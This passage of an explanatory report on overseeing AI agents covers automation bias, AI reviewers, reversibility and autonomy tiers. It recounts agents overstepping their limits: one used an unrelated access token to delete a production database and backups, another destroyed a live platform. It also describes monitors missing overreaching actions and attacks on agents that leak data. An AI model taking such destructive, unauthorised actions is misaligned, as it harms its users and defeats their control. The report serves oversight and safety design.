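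The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different, perhaps riskier, work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. They would also mislead if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

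### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

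Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The AI was fictitious and made many mistakes, so these figures don't carry over directly to hospitals.

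*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none. This is another reason to think Anthropic's testers did worse than people with a stake in the task would.

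But lack of effort is only part of the problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 36 people each did six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and in the other two had a silent defect that passed the checks, like the billing error. The participants readily spotted the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they fixed 28, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

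In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the compulsory checks, but in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, usually by testing the right thing. In five of those cases they failed to see what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

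Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of defect mattered even more than skill, since participants fixed the billing error 75% of the time and another defect only 8%. A company that uses one value of φ for all its agent's errors could therefore be badly wrong about some of them.

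A better display may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's report to list what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test, 12 users found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Do agents push people out of oversight?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight gets worse over time because overseeing an agent weakens the abilities it requires. The paper builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less able they are to take over when the machine fails.

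An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. If developers treat a tired user's quick approval as a sign of success and train later agents on it, the training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

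Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found some of this behaviour in interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them the authors' colleagues at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent at work. Many treated its plan as an accurate record of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that it "looked legit".

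Not all of this is a failure of oversight. Several developers let agents run freely on prototypes, while one read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. This roughly follows the checking rule, since an error in a prototype does little harm.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will help, but point out that explanations can mislead and that no display prevents fatigue after hours of approvals. A third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need much oversight. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has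 yet demonstrated.

The evidence is stronger for short-term fatigue than for a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic measured fatigue directly, within single sessions. For skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research on older kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early studies of AI use, such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, however, participants improved over a session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They saw how their first solutions had done before starting the second round, though practice may explain part of the gain.

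φ may fall as the agent gets better, even if reviewers lose no skill. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate on 10,000 invoices from 2% to 1%. The clerk, who now sees errors half as often, relaxes and catches 60% of them instead of 80%. The clerk misses 40 errors with either model, so the upgrade has not made the company any safer.

### AI checking AI

An AI checker doesn't tire and costs little. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which predates the post on the testers, explains how the automated check works. The check lets some actions through without review, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. For the rest, a model reviews the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one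 flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the two passes together wrongly blocked only 0.4%.

Anthropic also tried the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17%. In most of these misses, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who tells the agent to clean up a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the code's shared history. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples and helped Anthropic cut the miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure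 themselves.

Auto mode is designed to stop dangerous actions, and most wrong work isn't dangerous in that sense. It would allow the billing function that ignored refunds, because edits to files inside the project never reach the checking model.

AI reviewers often miss wrong work even when they are looking for it. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, review 90 patches that had passed the original tests, at low, medium and high effort. By the researchers' corrected labels, 55 of the patches were wrong. Opus at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and no other combination of model and effort accepted fewer. At low effort, Opus accepted 67%. Across all the reviews, the models rejected only 9% of the correct patches.

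These were hard cases, since every patch had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required what the failing test checks. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software relies on this kind of AI review, so they had little reason to make the AI reviewers look bad.

Such a check can still be worth buying, because the Opus reviews averaged about nine cents each. But a company shouldn't let the agent work alone just because an AI reviewer has approved the result.

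The checker may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded weaker models' answers gave them too much credit because it made some of the same mistakes.

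Asking more models doesn't necessarily reveal an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select the right answer.

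One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they give the same prompt to two agents and have more confidence in the result if both agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two agents can make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, and they give the same answer a third of the time when both are wrong, only 0.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If instead the second agent is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and they give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, that share rises to 3.4%, about eight times as high.

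A different model may still be a better reviewer than the one that did the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by a Claude model, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original. The study is small, and Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

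### Checking the checkers

Reviewing an agent's plan takes one decision, while reviewing its commands may take fifty. The reviewer can catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, such as an intention to pay disputed invoices along with the rest. But even if the plan is sound, the agent can make mistakes in carrying it out that the reviewer had no chance to catch. For example, an agent that plans to match each invoice to an order and pay those that match can still misread an account number.

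A sensible plan may make people less careful. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Users recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks also differed. Someone who approves a plan should therefore also check what the agent assumed while working.

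A company can estimate what share of errors its checkers catch by planting some. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that a person who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training. Suppose the invoice company plants 50 bad invoices among the month's 10,000, and the clerk catches 40 of them. The detection probability is then about 80%, although with only 50 planted invoices the true figure could be from about 67% to 89%. If the clerk also found 160 genuine errors that month, there were probably about 200 in all, of which about 40 got through.

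The planted errors need to resemble real ones. Programmers caught one kind of silent defect 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time, so a company that planted only obvious forgeries would overestimate how many real errors its clerk catches. The company also needs a separate control to keep it from paying any planted invoice. It can test an AI checker on the same errors, then use a table like the one for Anthropic's testers to count the errors that both the clerk and the AI miss.

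Planting errors might also keep people alert. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. But if alertness does fade that quickly, planting a few errors a month will measure the clerk's attention without improving it much.

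The override rate is the share of the agent's decisions that a person rejects or changes. It is easy to record but hard to interpret without planted errors. With a 2% error rate and 80% detection, the clerk rejects 1.6% of invoices. If that falls to 0.8%, the agent may be making half as many errors, or the clerk may be catching half as many. If the clerk still catches 40 of the 50 planted invoices, the agent has probably improved, but if the clerk catches only 20, the check has become less reliable.

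Mitchell and colleagues also recommend looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Dissanayake and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure itself. For example, a clerk whose manager worries about a low override rate can raise it by rejecting good invoices.

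## Which actions can be undone, and for how long?

Noticing an error helps only if people can still do something about it. Undoing an action is often easier than undoing its consequences. If an AI agent emails a customer the wrong price, the company can send a correction. But if the customer has already turned down another supplier because of the wrong price, the correction won't bring that supplier's offer back.

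*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it, a problem the paper calls "phantom compensation". The agent cannot reverse the supplier's reaction, so the only protection is to control when outsiders first see the offer.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

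- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is acting can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

An edit to a private file usually meets all three conditions. A payment stops meeting them once the money reaches the supplier, because the supplier must then agree to return it.

### From a file edit to a data leak

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: those with no effect (such as reading a file), restorable, compensable (a further action leads to an acceptable result at a known cost), hard to recover (someone else has to help, or the effort has no clear limit) and irreversible. The table applies these classes to illustrative examples of common office tasks. The time limits vary between companies and providers.

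| Action | Class | How to undo it | For how long | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a local file | Restorable | Go back to a saved version | While that version exists | Little, if nobody has used the file |
| Making a refundable booking | Compensable | Cancel it | Until the seller's deadline | A cancellation fee |
| Paying a supplier | Hard to recover | Ask the bank or the supplier for the money | Days, sometimes longer | The whole loss, if a fraudster has moved the money |
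| Signing a contract | Hard to recover | Negotiate a release | Depends on the contract and the law | The price of the release |
| Emailing a customer | Irreversible | Send a correction | Seconds, if the service delays sending | Whatever the customer did after reading it |
| Leaking private data | Irreversible | Change any leaked passwords | Never | Copies in other people's hands |

The order reflects how reversible each action is, not how much harm it can do. A thank-you note sent to the wrong customer can't be taken back, but it hardly matters. Deleting a database can stop a company's business for a day, even if the database can be restored.

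An action's class also depends on its details. A payment that the bank holds for a day is restorable during that day. A request to fetch a web page can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded test runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A rule that required approval for changes but not for reading would have stopped 18 of these actions. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read any data would have stopped all 29. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the second rule required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the first.

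Classifying tools is harder than the table suggests. Using AI assistance, Sufi reviewed 148 tools and agreed with the project's draft class for only 75. For 67 of the other 73, Sufi chose a less reversible class.

### Why a few irreversible actions matter so much

In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool uses by its customers' agents, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude judged each action separately, so it could miss combinations, such as deleting a file and then its backup. The sample also gives more weight to long programming jobs with many small edits, which probably lowers the share.

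Even a small share of irreversible actions can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and gets 2% of each kind wrong. If a reversible error costs $5 to fix and an irreversible one costs $5,000, the expected loss is $99 from the 992 reversible actions and $800 from the other eight, so 0.8% of the actions account for 89% of the loss. At equal error rates, those eight actions account for more than half the loss whenever an irreversible error costs more than 124 times as much as a reversible one.

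This makes checking cheaper, because reviewing eight actions costs $24 at the clerk's usual $3 each. By the checking rule, each check is worth about $80 if it finds 80% of errors. A mistake in most customer emails would cost far less than $5,000, so a company could narrow the list further.

But the calculation assumes that people find every reversible error in time. The 992 reversible actions contain about 20 errors. If people found 1% of those errors too late, and each one cost $5,000, the expected loss would rise by about $990, which is more than all the irreversible actions contribute.

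### Finding the error in time

Suppose the invoice company's bank holds every payment for 24 hours, and cancelling a wrong one during the hold costs $20 in staff time. After that, a wrong payment costs $5,000. Assume that the time until somebody notices an error follows an exponential distribution, which means that an error nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light in any given hour. The chance that somebody notices it during the hold is then

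q = 1 − 2^(−hold ÷ median time to notice)

| Median time to notice | Noticed within 24 hours (q) | Too late to cancel, out of 200 errors | Average loss from an error (L) | Hold needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 93.8% | about 13 | $331 | 26 hours |
| 3 days | 20.6% | about 159 | $3,973 | 13 days |

The bank's hold is the same in both rows. But when errors take a median of three days to notice, about four in five wrong payments can't be reversed in practice, because the money has gone before anyone knows to cancel them.

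Suppliers may not accept a 13-day hold, so the company would probably do better to find errors sooner. Doubling the hold to 48 hours would raise q from 21% to 37%, while cutting the median time to find an error to one day would raise it to 50%. A clerk might achieve that by checking the day's payments to new bank accounts each afternoon.

The exponential distribution is optimistic because it implies that every error eventually surfaces. If a fifth of errors never surface and the rest have a median of six hours, q falls from 94% to 75%, and no hold can raise it above 80%. Weekends also matter, because a 24-hour hold that starts on Friday evening ends before anyone is back at work.

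### Two deleted databases

In two well-documented accidents from 2026, people noticed the error almost at once but had no way to undo it themselves.

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. In April, its programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. According to the company's founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and, in nine seconds, used it to delete the volume that held both the production database and its backups.

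Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as drivers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the hosting company, Railway, still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Railway later recovered all the deleted data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), but this could not undo the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface too.

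The token was the other weak point. Crane had created it to manage domain names, without knowing it could also delete data. Crane says Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions, while Abdelwahab says it did but had not made the option obvious.

The second accident, in February, hit DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (2026) explains that Claude Code was managing the site's servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform started building duplicates of everything. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev gave it an archive containing the old file. The agent loaded the file, which listed the real course platform, and ran a command that destroys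 everything listed.

The agent had announced the command, and Grigorev let it run because it sounded logical. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The platform had no deletion protection and no separate backup out of the command's reach. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally.

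Both companies got their data back because their hosting provider happened to have a copy that neither had known it could count on. Data loss was the most common harm among the 72 incidents listed in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), all of which involved agents causing harm in real use. It accounted for 32 cases, and 62 of the 72 incidents involved no attacker. Deletions may be overrepresented, though, because people are more likely to notice a missing database than a wrong figure in one.

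### How to make actions reversible

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed GoEX, an early system for undoing agents' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to approve the code beforehand. Checking afterwards is safe only if people can undo the action or, failing that, if something limits the damage. GoEX could either have a language model write a reverse command and test it in an isolated copy, or save the old state and return to it. A reverse command uses fewer resources but may be wrong, while a saved state is more dependable but takes up storage and can slow other users down.

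Companies can now choose from several mechanisms, most of them older than AI agents.

A staging area holds an agent's changes without applying them. A person or program compares the result with the current version, then applies the changes together or discards them. Discarding them is easy because nothing outside the staging area has changed yet. A staging area protects a company only if the agent can't make changes any other way. Railway's dashboard has a staging area for project changes, but the agent at PocketOS bypassed the dashboard.

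Version control saves earlier versions of files so that people can return to them. But going back may erase what colleagues have done since. In eight tests, Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file that someone had edited after the agent, and lost the later edit every time. A merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it left the decision to a person. For similar reasons, the automated check in Claude Code now looks for unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it, according to Anthropic.

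Backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work, which neither PocketOS nor DataTalks.Club had arranged. They also need to be kept for longer than it takes to notice an error. If an agent corrupts a customer record and the company keeps backups for 30 days, by day 31 every backup contains the corrupted record.

Delayed execution suits actions that nobody can take back. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe how their system would handle an agent that books a trip:

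1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. Atomix lets these through immediately because the agent can cancel them.
2. The agent sends a confirmation email. Atomix holds it and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. If all the reservations succeed, Atomix releases the email.
4. If one fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order.

In a test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. But somebody must first label emails as irreversible, and Atomix doesn't check their content unless the company adds that step. Without that step, an email with the wrong price would go out as soon as the bookings succeeded.

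A spending limit can't reverse payments, but it caps the loss. If an agent can pay out at most $5,000 a day and nobody notices a fault for three days, the company can lose $15,000. An agent that passes work to ten others, each with its own $5,000 limit, could lose ten times as much. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore has the agents share one budget and keeps counting a payment against it when nobody knows whether the payment went through.

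A compensating transaction is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one, though it may do so only in part. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It cancels the hotel when it finds it is over budget, but the flight is non-refundable. Asking for both prices first, or placing holds that expire, would have avoided the loss. Compensation can also cause a new error. If the connection fails during a payment and the agent requests a refund to be safe, it may get a refund for a payment that never happened. It should first check whether the payment went through.

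An agent often can't tell which actions it can undo. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools that use a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The standard has a label for destructive tools but no field for how to undo their effects.

Since so few actions are irreversible, having a person approve them seems better than blocking them all. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rates a series of actions by its least reversible step and blocks any series with a low rating. Six models handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The system improved scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and the stronger models often did worse with it. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so blocking may still have been worthwhile in some cases.

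Undo features can also fail. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using an agent's recovery features in real work. Recovery failed in 45 cases and was only partial in 54. One person who undid a bad edit by the programming agent Aider also lost their own unsaved work. Another found that Kilo Code's "revert" command undid the main agent's changes but not its helper agents' changes. People are more likely to report a failure than a success, so the true failure rate is probably lower, but a company should still test recovery before relying on it. Grigorev's system now does this every night by building a new database from the latest backup and running a query to check that it works.

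## How do organisations sort tasks into autonomy tiers?

Working out the expected loss for every task an AI agent might do would often take longer than it is worth. Organisations can instead sort tasks into a few autonomy tiers, which are classes of tasks that get the same degree of autonomy and the same checks. For the agent that pays invoices, the procedure might look like this:

1. List the actions the agent can take. It reads invoices, matches them to orders, pays suppliers and updates suppliers' bank details.
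2. Score each action for how much harm an error would do, whether anyone would notice it, and whether they could undo it. A wrong match is easy to correct, but a wrong bank account can send every later payment to a fraudster.
3. Assign each action to a tier. The agent might match invoices alone, pay only with a clerk's approval, and have no permission to change bank details.
4. Set the checks for each tier, and decide what happens when no reviewer is available. IMDA recommends blocking the action by default.
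5. Move actions up or down a tier as evidence comes in.

It makes sense to score actions rather than whole jobs, because one job can include both harmless actions and dangerous ones.

### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA's framework (version 1.5, May 2026) lists factors for the scoring step. Some affect how much harm an error does, and others affect how likely an error is.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
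|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Harm | Summarising internal meetings | Making financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Harm | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| External systems | Both | Internal tools only | Sending data to other companies, reading untrusted web pages |
| Scope of action | Harm | Reading a database | Changing it, or operating any program on a computer |
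| Reversibility | Harm | Scheduling meetings | Emailing people outside the company |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a meeting | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent that the company can't inspect |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

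The list isn't meant to be complete, and it leaves out whether anyone would notice an error. Two agents could score the same on all nine factors even if automated tests cover one agent's work and nobody looks at the other's. IMDA discusses human oversight later in the framework, but a company that uses this list for scoring should add a factor for how likely errors are to be noticed.

Autonomy is an awkward factor to include, because the score is supposed to help decide how much autonomy to give. A company can avoid this problem by scoring the other factors first, choosing a tier, and then asking whether the remaining risk is tolerable. IMDA also recommends the last step, but it does not weight the factors or set a threshold.

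IMDA also suggests requiring approval when an agent does something unusual, whatever its tier. One of its examples is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

### Dayos and its IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells agents for back-office work, provides the framework's most detailed example of tiers. It replaced its own ServiceNow help-desk system with an agent in 45 days, cutting licence costs by $121,000 a year. Before launch, it scored every type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

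| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes an action, adjusts it until the user is satisfied, and closes the ticket. A reviewer audits a selection biweekly. |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix. An engineer must approve it. |
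| 3. High severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Tier 1 depends on the claim that all its actions are reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can copy confidential files before the next audit, and an engineer can't undo that by resetting the password again. The user's confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one who gives it. Access requests have the same problem, and it is not obvious how they differ from the permission changes in Tier 3.

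The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so it could treat a dangerous ticket as routine. If it did this with 2% of Tier 3 tickets, a company with 100 Tier 3 tickets among its 1,000 a month would have two such mistakes a month. In a press release about the case, Dayos (2026) says that access controls on the tools block unauthorised actions, whatever the agent has concluded. An agent that mistook a software release for a status inquiry still could not release anything.

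Neither IMDA nor Dayos reports how many tickets the agent has handled, how often it was wrong or what the audits found. Dayos also sells the underlying product, at $60,000 a year for the basic version. So the case is a useful example of how to sort tasks, but it doesn't show that automating 60% of tickets is safe.

### MSD's five levels

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts its AI agents into five levels of agency, according to IMDA. The levels are based on factors such as what an agent may do, which data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through MSD's usual AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the people who oversee the company's IT architecture, with testing where appropriate. Before it allows the highest levels, MSD also requires software that enforces its policies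 while the agent runs. It was still introducing that software when IMDA described the case.

By default, MSD limits agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own system. The vendor will have tested its agent there, but perhaps not on actions that involve several companies' systems.

Rating a whole agent is quicker than rating each task, but it gives the agent's safest and riskiest actions the same level. A company could use levels like MSD's to decide whether to deploy an agent, and tiers like Dayos's to decide which of its actions need approval. MSD and Dayos both stop well short of full autonomy for their riskiest work, as does the bank OCBC, whose agents draft documents but make no decisions. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at the lowest three of their five levels of permission.

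### Two questions or eleven?

A small team may want something simpler. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the software company PostHog, Yoon (2026) asks only whether the agent's work is easy to check and its mistakes are easy to undo.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Level 3: the agent works alone | Level 2: the agent does the work, but a safety check comes before the final step |
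| Hard to check | Level 1: a person reviews drafts | Level 0: a person does the work with the agent's help |

PostHog's rewrite of its SQL parser, the program that interprets database queries, was at Level 2. The engineer barely read the agent's code, because a program could check whether the parser gave the right results. But every query at PostHog passes through the parser, so the company tried the new parser alongside the old one before switching over in stages. A change to PostHog's feature flags, which control what each customer sees, was at Level 0. No search could find all the code that relied on the old design, and a mistake would have affected live customers. The engineer made the core change by hand and left the simpler follow-up work to agents.

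*Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of tasks. Besides verifiability, reversibility and criticality (how bad a failure would be), they are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, required resources, constraints, how much context an agent needs, and how subjective success is.

The two can be compared on a task that is easy to check but impossible to undo, such as permanently deleting customer records once the legal limit for keeping them has passed. A program can easily check each record's date against the limit, but nobody can restore a deleted record.

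Yoon's questions put this task at Level 2, so the agent can compile the list, but the check must come before the deletion. Of the DeepMind characteristics, high verifiability favours automated checks with little need to trust the agent, while irreversibility calls for tighter control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* has no formula for combining the two, but for high-stakes work it recommends permissions that last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. If an irreversible, critical task fails, the system should stop or call a person, whereas it can reassign a reversible one.

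Both schemes therefore lead to a check before the deletion, though Yoon's does so faster. The longer DeepMind list works better for routine appointment reminders, which are also easy to check and impossible to take back. Yoon's questions would put them at Level 2 as well, unless a company takes "costly to undo" to mean harmful. The DeepMind list includes criticality as a separate factor, so a company can see that a wrong reminder matters much less than a lost record.

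*HAIF* combines scores using a table with four inputs: how well defined the task is, how easy it is to verify, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done the task before. If the task is well defined and easy to verify, and the agent has a long record of doing it well, a person reviews every output when an error would be serious, but only a sample afterwards when it would be moderately serious. Reversibility isn't a separate input, so if an agent made a moderately harmful deletion, any review could come after the records were gone.

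A program, rather than a person, can do the check before an irreversible action. Suppose an agent choosing records to delete wrongly selects 1% of the records, and a program catches 99% of those mistakes. One record in 10,000 is then still wrong. Paying a clerk $3 per record to find 80% of the remaining errors is worthwhile only if a wrongful deletion costs more than about $37,500. Having the clerk check a sample and the total count before approving the whole batch would be much cheaper, and would also help if the agent had misread the legal limit and selected thousands of wrong records at once.

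### How much evidence does a promotion need?

A company can start with shadow running, where the agent does the task but nobody uses its output. For invoices, the agent would prepare each payment while the clerk worked as before, and the company would compare the agent's payments with the clerk's and investigate any differences. This takes extra time, but the agent's mistakes can't cause a wrong payment.

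The company can then let the agent handle a small share of the real work. IMDA suggests limiting which people can use the agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave programming agents only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies and plans to include contractors later.

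How many error-free cases are enough? If the true error rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the company needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For an error rate of p = 1%, n is 299. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good approximation. The table shows n for this rate and for the three break-even rates from the invoice example.

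| Claimed error rate | Error-free cases needed if reviewers find every error | If they find 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.8% | 51 | 64 |
| Below 1.4% | 213 | 266 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 373 |
| Below 0.15% | 1,996 | 2,495 |

The last row requires about three times as many cases as the 670 that Laplace's rule gave earlier, because this calculation gives 95% confidence rather than a best estimate. If reviewers find only 13.6% of errors, claiming an error rate below 1% takes about 2,200 cases in which they find no errors.

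An agent can easily fail this test even if it is good enough. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. A company can instead decide in advance to allow two errors in 628 cases, which supports the same claim, and the agent would then pass 39% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and alike. Suppose 300 invoices come from ten suppliers, and the agent gets either all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong. The company then has only ten independent cases, which are enough to claim only that the error rate is below 26%. It also can't use routine invoices as evidence about unusual ones.

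Some proposals count time instead of cases. *HAIF* recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles before an agent moves to its second, third and fourth tiers, provided errors stay below a threshold. Suppose a team gives an agent 20 tasks of one type in each two-week cycle. *HAIF* suggests initially checking 20% of the output at the third tier, so the team would have checked only 32 tasks after eight cycles. Even if all 32 were right, the true error rate could be almost 9%. At that pace, checking 299 cases would take nearly three years. For tasks this infrequent, the team would do better to test the agent on past cases or keep the approval gate.

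Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose giving an agent more autonomy one skill at a time. Reviewers must correct its work less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier, the correction rate must be low, and a person must authorise the change. Taken literally, the first condition would never promote an agent that has never needed correction, because its correction rate can't fall. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they recommend planting errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Their small pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers but did not test whether the promotion rule works.

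### Faster down than up

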